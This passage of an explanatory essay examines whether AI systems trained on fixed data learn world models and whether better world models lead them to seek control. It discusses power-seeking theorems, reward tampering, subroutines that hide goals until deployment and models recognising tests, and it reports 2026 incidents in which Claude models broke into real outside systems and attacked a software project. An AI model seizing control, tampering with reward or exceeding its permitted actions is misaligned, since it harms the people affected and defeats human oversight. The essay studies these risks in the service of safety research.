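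The same calculation applies to a controller that learned from the caretaker's logs without the weather column. It therefore predicts that the room will be warm 73% of the time with the valve closed, when the correct figure is 45%. If each day's weather is independent of the last, this error of 0.28 limits the controller to a depth of 8, or three trials.

However, a system fails the standard if it does badly at even one goal, so it may still do well at others. The controller whose model used the 70% figure would still open the valve on cold days and would get warm rooms as often as one with a perfect model. The bets in the proof are also unusual because the controller can't correct its first choice later, as it usually can in heating. The theorem therefore limits how wide a range of long tasks a poorly informed system can do reliably, but it doesn't show that such a system would fail at any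 particular dangerous one. The system might still be able to carry out a harmful sequence of actions that the records cover well.

The theorem also concerns a single, unchanging environment. Richens and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt that agents that adapt to many changes in their environment must have learned a causal model. To achieve goals in one building, a controller may need to know how likely a warm room and low boiler pressure are to occur together after the valve opens. It doesn't need to know whether one causes the other, though that could become important once an engineer replaces the boiler.

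### Agents with one-step goals

An agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a world model in this sense. It only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

Richens and colleagues prove this with environments where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are. Watching an optimal agent therefore reveals nothing about them, and an estimate of *P* could be wrong by as much as 1. A heating controller that aimed only at the next thermometer reading could work well with just a ranking of valve settings for each situation.

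Developers could therefore remove one pressure toward learning a world model by giving a system only immediate goals. The system could still learn one for other reasons, such as also being trained to predict the logs.

### Randomness and hidden states

Few real systems observe everything in their surroundings, and many choose actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

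An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two incompatible bets gets at least half of the best possible success rate without knowing anything about its environment. The extended theorem therefore requires *δ* to be below one half. It also allows larger errors. For *P* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error limit is 0.12 instead of 0.07.

The extension to hidden states applies even to an agent that receives the same observation in every state and so can never tell where it is. The proof works because the goals it uses have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually complete all the trials, so it needs knowledge only for its first choice. The goals also refer to the true state of the environment, so the agent can achieve one without realising it.

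Cifuentes acknowledges that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. An agent with useless sensors could then be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. Both points matter when applying the theorem to real controllers, because developers usually define a heating task by thermometer readings and want the rooms warm by a certain hour.

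Another of Cifuentes's results strengthens the original theorem, at least for deterministic agents, by showing that an agent doesn't have to be very general before its choices reveal an accurate model. The experimenter can use much simpler bets, such as one warm room in one trial against an unbroken run of cold rooms. If *P* is 0.3, an optimal controller prefers a run of three cold rooms (34%) to one warm room (30%), but prefers one warm room to a run of four cold ones (24%). These two choices place *P* between 0.28 and 0.32.

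### A world model learned from random behaviour

These proofs apply regardless of how the agent got its knowledge. For their own experiments, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and recorded between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour in it. Each agent learned a model from one such record and used it to plan. The researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agent's choices, using a simpler version of the procedure.

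With goals up to a depth of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Agents trained on more steps could also achieve longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's standard, but the procedure still recovered fairly accurate models on average.

Random behaviour gives much better coverage than a competent caretaker. In this environment, 10,000 steps provide an average of 100 records for each combination of state and action. But none of the agents chose its own data or saw the results of its own decisions during training. According to the theorem, an agent's knowledge limits its control, whether it learned by acting or from recorded data, so a fixed dataset limits control only where it leaves the effects of actions unknown. Richens and colleagues still expect agents to need some online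 learning where an environment is too complex to model in advance.

### A robot arm that learned mostly from video

The theorem concerns idealised agents, so it is little help in judging how much control real systems get from records. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) report one of the clearest tests on physical equipment. They trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The model learned to predict a compressed description of hidden parts of a video, rather than every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

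Internet video doesn't record what commands would produce the movements it shows. The researchers therefore froze this model and trained a second one on top of it, using less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated remotely. The recordings included failures as well as successes, and had no rewards or task labels. The second model learned to use the current image and a proposed gripper movement to predict the description of the next image.

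To control an arm, the system needs a picture of the desired result. It then repeats these steps:

1. Sample 800 possible movements and predict the outcome of each.
2. Compare the predictions with the description of the goal picture, and sample again around the movements that came closest. Repeat this for ten rounds.
3. Carry out the chosen movement, which is at most about 13 centimetres.
4. Take a new image and start again.

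The researchers tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They ran ten trials of each task in each laboratory and compared the system with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 system | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
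| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The system controlled a physical robot after training on a fixed dataset, and almost all the video in that dataset contained no robot commands. Feedback can also compensate for an inaccurate model. In one test, the movement that the model rated best was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one. Because the system observes its surroundings again after every movement, an error like that slows it down but may not make it fail.

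Longer tasks remained difficult. Assran and colleagues explain that prediction errors build up over longer plans, while the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The system planned one movement at a time, taking 16 seconds for each. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well, so the result involved some trial and error on the real arm, although none of it trained the model.

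### A Minecraft player trained on recordings

Long tasks are easier to test in a game. In Minecraft, players explore a world made of blocks, collect materials and craft tools. To get a diamond, a player needs a series of tools, each of which helps to obtain the next. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to do this from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The agent had no contact with the game during training. A world model first learned to predict the next video frames from the previous frames and the player's actions. The researchers then added a policy, which learned to imitate the players, and a component that predicted rewards. Finally, the policy practised by reinforcement learning inside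 the world model, using predicted frames and rewards.

Two design choices address problems with learning from someone else's decisions. The world model does not receive the agent's task as input, so its predictions depend on actions and not on the task. Otherwise it might learn that players who are looking for diamonds tend to find them, whatever they do. The later stages of the world model's training also excluded recordings selected for their success, because those would have made its predictions too optimistic.

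The agent played 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in seven (0.7%). Training by imitation alone gave worse results, and practice inside the world model helped most with the later, harder items. An imitation-trained agent that started from Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

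The drop from 90% to 0.7% is what one would expect if small errors matter more over longer tasks, but some of the world model's flaws were not small. It could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. When a person played inside the world model instead of the real game, 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, worked.

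Minecraft agents have also found diamonds by learning online, without any human recordings. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent trained with an earlier version of Dreamer did so within 100 million steps of play, or about 1,400 hours, which is less than Dreamer 4's contractors recorded. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier figure counts discoveries during training, and those agents had simpler crafting controls and could read their inventory directly.

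Dreamer 4 also needed few examples of actions. Its world model was trained on all the video but only 100 hours of the matching mouse and keyboard records. It gained 85% of the benefit of having all the action records on one measure of image accuracy, and 100% on another. In a second test, the model received actions from only one of the game's three regions. It still gained 76% and 80% of the benefit on the same measures in the other two regions, which have different landscapes and materials and which it had seen only on video. Together with the 62 hours of robot recordings behind V-JEPA 2's planning, these results suggest that a world model can learn most of what it needs from passive video, and can learn the effects of a particular body or set of controls from a modest amount of action data.

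Minecraft is far simpler than a physical building, and its rules are the same in every copy. Dreamer 4 was trained on a fixed dataset, but it is not consequence-invariant, because the last stage of its training rewarded predicted consequences. A system can therefore practise control without acting in its environment, if its records are good enough to build a simulator from.

### Language models operating robots

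General-purpose language models have much broader knowledge than either of these systems, but are worse at moving things. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of twelve language models from five companies on simulated and real robots. The paper, written for Anthropic, describes the models as having no robotics training. But leading models are also trained by reinforcement learning on their own attempts at other tasks, so the results don't show what training on a fixed dataset alone would achieve. The tests did not include Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Mythos 5.1.

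The models controlled the robots by choosing each movement or motor force directly, writing a program to do so, training a new controller by reinforcement learning, or giving instructions to a controller that someone else had already trained. A combined score that excluded high-level walking and navigation ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

The models mostly failed at direct control. With a robot arm, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of attempts at simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from a collapsed position. Some did better with a four-legged robot, writing programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But Claude Opus 4.6 never got the four-legged robot to its feet when the starting positions included lying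 on its back.

Much of this weakness has little to do with knowledge of physics. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions per second, while the models made one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models chose each action. The models also had trouble working out where things were. A cursor that reported the object and distance at a chosen point in the image raised Mythos Preview's success on ten kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. For walking robots, a compass reading helped more than most additional images did. An accurate world model is of limited use to a system that doesn't know the present state of the world. The theorem of Richens and colleagues leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that the agent sees everything.

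One test resembled the bets in the theorem. The models saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out all of a robot's movements in advance, with no camera. They generally struggled at first but improved after practice runs, and Mythos Preview did well after only one. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed any trial, even after twenty practice runs.

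The failures on a real robot dog were similar. Every model that tried to steer it through one lap of the office hallways failed, usually because it missed a turn or lost track of the robot's position. One model treated a rubbish bin as out of the way, walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Another, Grok 4.1 Fast, steered towards the target table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

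On a standard set of 40 kitchen tasks, every model succeeded much more often when it supervised a trained arm controller than when it controlled the arm directly. All of the models still did worse than the controller on its own, partly because they overrode it when it was right. On three new tasks that the controller could never complete alone, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

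Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will underestimate what it can do once it is connected to other robotic systems. This also applies to a model trained only on a fixed dataset. For example, if a heating firm connected such a model to a controller that had already learned by trial and error over two winters, the model could use the controller's skill without having learned how the radiators respond.

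## Whether a better world model makes control-seeking more likely

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to achieve many long goals must have an accurate world model, but it does not follow that a system with an accurate world model can achieve such goals. A weather model can predict a storm accurately without acting on the prediction. The worry behind the restriction is that a system with a better world model is more inclined to seek control. Whether it is depends on what the system does with its knowledge as well as on how much it knows.

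### What control-seeking requires

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is one of the fullest statements of the worry. It describes AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. These systems also have strategic awareness, meaning that the models they plan with represent the effects of gaining and keeping power fairly accurately. Carlsmith's hypothesis is that such systems would by default have reasons to seek power, because it helps with many different objectives. Carlsmith estimated the chance of a resulting existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

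In a later essay, Carlsmith divides the requirements more finely. The right-hand column of this table adds what a better world model would contribute to each requirement.

| Requirement | Meaning | Contribution of a better world model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan | The system can search over plans and choose among them by some criterion | Predicts what each plan would lead to |
| Behaviour driven by planning | Its actions in the case at hand come from that search | None |
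| Coherence | Its later behaviour carries the plan out | Little |
| Consideration of seizing power | The search includes such a plan and recognises its benefits | Makes this possible, but does not ensure it |
| Concern for outcomes | Some part of its motivation is about causing results in the world | None |
| Long enough time horizon | It cares about results far enough ahead to gain power and use it | None |
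| Overall incentive | Seeking power looks better to it than every alternative | Can point either way |

A world model therefore provides part of what a system needs to plan, but it doesn't provide motives. A language model may be able to plan but still produce its outputs without following a plan. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may correctly predict that extra computers would help but lack the time to acquire them.

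The last row is the hardest to assess. Carlsmith compares the system's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on the chance of success *p*, how much the system values the power (*A*, for ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (*I*, for inhibition), how bad failure would be (*F*) and how satisfactory the alternative is (*S*). On a simple way of combining these, the system seeks power if

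*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

Suppose a heating controller could try to lock the caretaker out of the valves, with *A* = 20, *I* = 2, *F* = 4 and *S* = 5. It would try if it estimated its chance of success at more than 41%. If it wrongly estimated the chance at 50%, it would try, and a better world model that corrected the estimate to 10% would stop it. But a better world model might also reveal a plan with a 90% chance of success, or a way to keep the rooms warm without locking the caretaker out. If the latter raised *S* to 17, even the 90% plan would not be worth trying.

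These effects no longer conflict when a system could take over the world easily and in many ways. Failure is then so unlikely that *F* hardly matters, and the system can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. Its choice then depends only on whether *A* exceeds *S*. Carlsmith thinks that much of the classic literature assumes this extreme case, and that the incentives are much less clear outside it.

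### Theorems about power

Several theorems try to show that seeking power is the normal result of pursuing a goal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines two of them. The better known, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), defines the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that the best policy would collect starting there, *γ* is the discount factor, and the average E runs over possible reward functions. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many different goals.

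Suppose a heating controller that is on can move to any of three working modes and stay there, while one that is off stays off. Each of these four final states has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Being off then has a power of 0.5, the average reward of one state. Being on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three rewards. If the controller had to choose one of the four states permanently, off would be the best choice only a quarter of the time.

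Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the rewards. Actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with a single option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

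In these theorems, only the rewards are uncertain. The environment is given, and *V*\* is the value of the best possible policy, which already takes into account where every action leads. Because the theorems don't vary how much the agent knows, they cannot show that learning more about the world makes an agent seek more power.

In the example, a controller that did not know which of the four buttons led to which state, and pressed one at random, would switch itself off a quarter of the time. A fully informed controller would switch itself off just as often, but only when its reward favoured being off. If there were just two buttons, "off" and "on", random pressing would switch the controller off half the time, and knowledge would reduce that to a quarter (ignoring the extra step needed to pick a mode). Knowledge makes behaviour fit the goal more closely, but its average effect on shutdown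 depends on how the options are divided among the available actions.

The other theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), concerns an agent that moves resources between regions. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will take resources from it whenever they are useful elsewhere. If it cares about the region by at most an amount *c*, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*. For example, a controller that gave the east wing of the building little weight would let it go cold to heat the west wing. Here too the agent knows what each allocation will produce, and the result depends on the weights. Thorstad points out that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight.

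Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems prove too little to support the worry. Showing that power would help an agent achieve its goals does not show that the agent would pursue power, let alone that it would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they have other goals too.

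Counting reward functions is also weak evidence of which ones developers will choose. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. With three working modes and nine states in Dreamland, the best of the twelve would be in Dreamland for 75% of reward functions. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now prefer to go there. Either a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same, in which case we learn little about shutdown by counting them, or developers could solve the problem by adding Dreamland.

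Thorstad also objects that agents in the models are wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. Existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so a system with a better world model would presumably understand better what people consider wrong, though it might not act on that understanding. These objections leave the worry unproven, but it could still be correct, since choosing a safe reward may be difficult in practice.

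### When knowledge does matter

A different argument gives knowledge a more direct role. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), consider an agent that has to work out from experience what earns it reward. Suppose a caretaker types a high number into the heating controller whenever the rooms are comfortable. Two hypotheses fit every record so far: that the reward depends on comfort, and that it depends on the number that reaches the computer. An agent that tested them would find the second one correct, and could then do best by securing the number permanently, which includes stopping anyone from interfering. In outline, the argument assumes that:

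1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the number itself is the reward.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. It has a wide enough range of actions that interfering with the reward is possible.
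6. It can usually beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

A better world model matters for the first assumption, because an agent with a cruder model might never generate the second hypothesis. The other assumptions concern planning, built-in biases, opportunities and skill. A predictor trained on a fixed dataset receives no reward that depends on its actions and cannot run the test during training, so the argument does not apply to it, however good its world model is. The argument could apply to a system that developers first train on records and then reward for its actions.

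### A predictor with no concept of itself

In the July 2019 forum post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a predictor whose world model contains no concept of "me". It would learn by filling in hidden parts of stored data, such as text from the internet. It might know from news reports that a supercomputer in Mexico runs an AI project, but not that it is itself that project.

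To find a cure for cancer, developers would have a program search the world model for the most likely future in which somebody discovers one, then try the treatment. Byrnes suggested considering only futures in which the discoverers have no AI oracle, so that the predictor would not have to predict its own answers. The post argues that a system that does not know it exists will not try to deceive anyone or preserve itself.

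A commenter doubted that anyone could build such a system, because knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it. Training may therefore produce a self-model whether or not developers want one, and they have no way of telling in advance whether it will. Byrnes conceded that two of the post's examples were wrong. Another commenter pointed to evolution, which has no self-awareness but still produces something like self-preservation and resource acquisition.

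Fixed data weakens the first objection, since records written before a model existed contain none of its effects, although they do contain the effects of similar systems. A model trained partly on conversations with its predecessors, as GPT-6 Astra was, learns what AI systems are and how people respond to them. It then needs only to recognise that it is one to acquire a concept of itself, and users or developers often tell it this in the input.

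Two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes no longer considered self-unawareness necessary. He thought it might even make the world model worse, because a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. His new proposal relied on fixing the training data and their order before training began. After training, developers would freeze the model, use it only to answer questions, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI.

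The post argues that this is safe because gradient descent does not reward making future data easier to predict, so later training steps would be as likely to remove a strategy for doing so as to keep it. A note added afterwards says Byrnes became less confident of this because of the manipulative predictions discussed in a later post. Byrnes also lost enthusiasm for the whole approach after coming to think that general intelligence probably requires reinforcement learning. This second doubt is about what such a predictor could achieve, not whether it would be safe.

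### An agent in a sealed room

Developers could also leave an agent's knowledge unrestricted but give it nothing to gain from power over the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed such an agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), and argue that it would keep doing its task "even if it became omniscient".

The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in replies and rewards. It chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are zero. The agent might be able to persuade the operator to do something outside, but its rewards would be settled before the operator did it. The agent can plan and may understand power perfectly, which are two of Carlsmith's requirements, but it does not meet another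 because its time horizon is too short for outside power to be useful.

However, the agent has to learn its world model and could learn a misleading one. As in the argument about the caretaker's number, it might conclude that its reward is whatever the computer's memory holds. Somebody outside could alter that memory after the episode, so power over the outside world would seem useful to the agent after all. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the agent's past experience cannot rule this model out.

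To deal with this, Cohen and colleagues penalise models for the memory they need to simulate events during an episode. A model that needs *ℓ* memory cells gets a prior weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. If *β* is one half, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less plausible at the start. They assume that the true environment is among the models considered, and that an accurate model needs more memory if its rewards depend on what the agent's actions cause outside. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as *β* approaches zero. They prove separately that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often.

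The proof's weak point is that it does not cover the time before the agent settles. Cohen and colleagues reply informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Their only support for the memory assumption is a loose comparison to the better game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, which used more memory in larger environments. The algorithm also needs far more computation than any real computer can provide.

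The agent learns by reinforcement from its own actions, so it provides little evidence about fixed datasets. It is relevant here because it suggests that a system with a nearly complete world model and an active planner need not seek control. In this design, control-seeking depends mainly on when the rewards stop.

### Goals inside a predictor

A system trained only to predict might still contain a part that plans. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, address this possibility for models trained to imitate people. They argue that such a model is unlikely to gain total control over humanity, because no human ever has, so doing it would be very poor imitation, which training discourages. They then try to rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

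One of these, which they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that good prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to. A subroutine that makes those decisions has a goal, namely an accurate prediction, and could serve it best by first taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that the subroutine would need a model of what its own decisions do, and could have either of two:

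- In Model N, its decisions affect only the computation that produces the prediction.
- In Model M, its decisions change the state of a computer on Earth, and through it possibly the rest of the world.

Both models can include everything the system knows about people and the Earth, but only Model M adds a link from the subroutine's decisions to events outside the computation. Both fit the system's experience equally well, because no decision has had a visible outside effect before the computation finished. Learners generally favour the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, and Cohen and Hutter argue that Model N is much simpler. If each extra bit of description halves a model's initial plausibility, a link that takes 20 bits to describe makes Model M about a million times less plausible. Further training on the same kind of data would not change those odds.

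Cohen and Hutter argue that the link requires an extra rule, even if a good model of the Earth already includes the computer on which the system runs. Such a model describes what the computer actually does. To compare decisions, the subroutine also has to predict what would follow from decisions it does not take, so it needs a rule for feeding each possible decision into the model.

This is the clearest case for separating knowledge from control-seeking, because the subroutine could represent everything about the world except its own ability to affect it. But a model that has learned in detail how AI systems run and how their outputs reach people has most of the parts of Model M. Model M still requires the extra rule, though specifying that rule might take far fewer than 20 bits.

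Cohen and Hutter also consider a subroutine that has some other goal and imitates people well during training only to protect that goal until deployment. During training, it would do nothing useful except approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A fixed signal could do that just as well, so they expect training to gradually remove the subroutine or repurpose it for something more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, and it leaves open the earlier worry that a model with its own goals may be a simple solution.

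Goals can also come from the data. Bengio and colleagues warn that language models trained to predict the next word may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The model would then pick up the goal from the behaviour it imitates, without needing a hidden subroutine. Cohen and Hutter's argument implies a limit on the harm this could do. For example, a model that continues a story about an AI takeover will write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. But their conclusion is about human extinction and doesn't rule out lesser harms. If the caretaker had a habit of hiding overrides from the owner, a controller that imitated the caretaker would hide them too, and a more accurate imitator would hide them more convincingly.

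### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues want to remove this route too by storing most text as records of who said what, so that the predictor estimates whether a statement is true instead of continuing it as its author might. They specify what this conversion must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

They then ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In their design, a guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so an increase in risk from 0.1% to 1% raises them by about 2.3. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, taken together, would still raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit with the guardrail in place. It could do this only by underestimating harm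 where it matters. The theorem states that at every step of training,

*P*(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. *R*_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are still random. *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This limit holds in each band, so it also holds for the average over all bands.

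The argument for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 healthy users before the chatbot could seriously harm them all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

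That number depends heavily on the errors being independent, which is only an illustrative assumption and not part of the theorem. A single mistaken belief, for example that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of predictors held it, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues argue that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different loss band. But *R*_shell is the maximum over all bands, so the move helps only if such errors are rare in the other band too.

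They argue that *C*_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favours harmful effects. Training could then raise the share of dangerous predictors only if danger were correlated with something it does favour, such as coherence or a good fit to the data. Goal-directed planning is the obvious way this could happen. If networks that plan internally also predict better, training could favour them without rewarding any effect on the world, and *C*_bad could be large. Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, which might show that the factors are too large but could not prove that they are small.

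Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result that does not need *C*_bad. As a predictor approaches the probabilities that its data and prior justify, its guarded behaviour approaches that of an ideal predictor. If the ideal predictor is safe behind the guardrail, the real one becomes safe as well. For such a system, a better world model reduces the risk because it corrects underestimates of harm. Gaps in a fixed dataset could therefore make the system less safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards.

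The strongest objection to relying on this result is that it covers only the predictor, which a short planning program can turn into an agent. The agent gets its motive and time horizon from the program and its strategic awareness from the predictor. A more accurate predictor makes this agent more capable, including at gaining control. A developer can include the guardrail, but someone with a copy of the predictor can build an agent without it.

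### Incidents in 2026

Two investigations in 2026 show that existing AI systems can behave in ways that don't match what they know. Both involved Claude models trained with reinforcement learning as well as on fixed data, so their behaviour does not show what a pure predictor would do.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reviewed four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The models might have done less damage if they had understood their situation more accurately and acted on that understanding.

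The UK AI Security Institute's findings suggest that "if" matters. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed a test in which a Claude model had acted against a real software project. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. It could recognise the harm, as Thorstad would expect of a sophisticated system, but this did not reliably affect what it did.

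In both investigations, the models went beyond what their testers intended in order to complete an assigned task. This is a weaker form of control-seeking than pursuing lasting power for some distant goal. Reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks is a plausible cause. Testing the same model before and after this training would help check this, since a model acquires much of its general knowledge in pretraining. Comparing different models is less informative. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replay, which counts against a simple link between capability and control-seeking, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the drop in attacks may therefore come from a better world model that helps them recognize tests.

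## How learning continues after training on a fixed dataset

Even when the training dataset is fixed, a model with frozen parameters can learn while people use it, because its outputs can affect its later inputs. Its developers can also train a successor on records that those outputs have altered. Fixing the dataset therefore limits what a system knows at release, but not necessarily what it or its successors know later.

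### Trial and error with frozen parameters

A heating controller could receive the last 100 days of valve settings and room temperatures as input. If it had chosen those settings at random, the input would contain the experiment that is missing from the caretaker's logs, and a simple comparison would usually show that opening the valve warms the room. The controller could benefit from this even with frozen parameters, as long as they encode a general method of trying things out and using the results.

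A model can learn a learning method from records of other agents learning. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained separate reinforcement learning agents on many small tasks and saved everything each agent did, from its early, unskilled attempts to its final, skilled ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each recorded action from the steps before it. Because the recorded agents improved over time, the transformer could predict their next actions well only by learning how they improved.

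In one task, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a grid of 81 squares. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions appeared in the training data. On mostly unseen combinations, the frozen model explored, used what it had found in earlier attempts and ended up close to the best possible score. It also learned in fewer steps than the agents it had imitated. In one test, the researchers achieved this by keeping only every tenth attempt in the agents' records, so that the model imitated a faster learner.

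The model's input has to cover two to four whole attempts for it to learn a nearly optimal method, and the training records have to show someone learning. A model trained only on expert play failed to explore in most of the tasks. Logs from a caretaker who already knows the building would probably have the same problem, because they wouldn't show the caretaker learning about it.

Training scored this model only on its predictions and never rewarded it for reaching a goal. In use, it still pursued rewards because the agents it imitated had done so. Removing rewards from training therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to seek them by imitation.

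### Learning to run experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether records can also teach a model to discover causes. Each task had five variables, *A* to *E*, with randomly drawn causal links between them. For the first five steps, the agent could set one variable at a time to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. A cue then indicated one variable, and the agent had to make its value as high as possible.

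The training data came from an expert program that set each variable in turn, worked out the causal links between variables and then chose the best intervention. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own during training. The researchers also excluded from the training data every case in which *D* influenced *E*, even indirectly, although the two could still be correlated through a common cause. In the tests, the strongest influence on *E* ran through *D*, and in one set of tests *D* was the best variable to change. To succeed, the agent had to find and use a causal link that was absent from its training data.

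The agent's rewards were close to optimal in both sets of tests. Cruder rules can also earn some reward, such as repeating the intervention that had coincided with the highest value of *E* or choosing the variable most strongly related to *E*. But the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of the four such rules the researchers tried.

Further experiments show what this ability depends on:

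- **Variety in the records.** The original training data covered 1,277 arrangements of links. With 428, the agent still generalised, but less well. With 195, it did poorly on new arrangements.
- **Freedom to act.** When the researchers replaced the five experimental steps with five steps of watching, the agent did much worse, though better than with no information at all.
- **Similar mathematics.** An agent trained on linear relationships still earned over 75% of the optimal reward on nonlinear ones.

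Another version had ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had never appeared in the training data.

Written explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the agent saw images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture, and a hidden rule determined which of these features mattered for the reward. The agent could change a feature of one object to make an object unique, then pick up the unique object to see whether it earned a reward. During training it also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that the hidden feature was shape. Agents trained without the explanations learned and generalised much less well.

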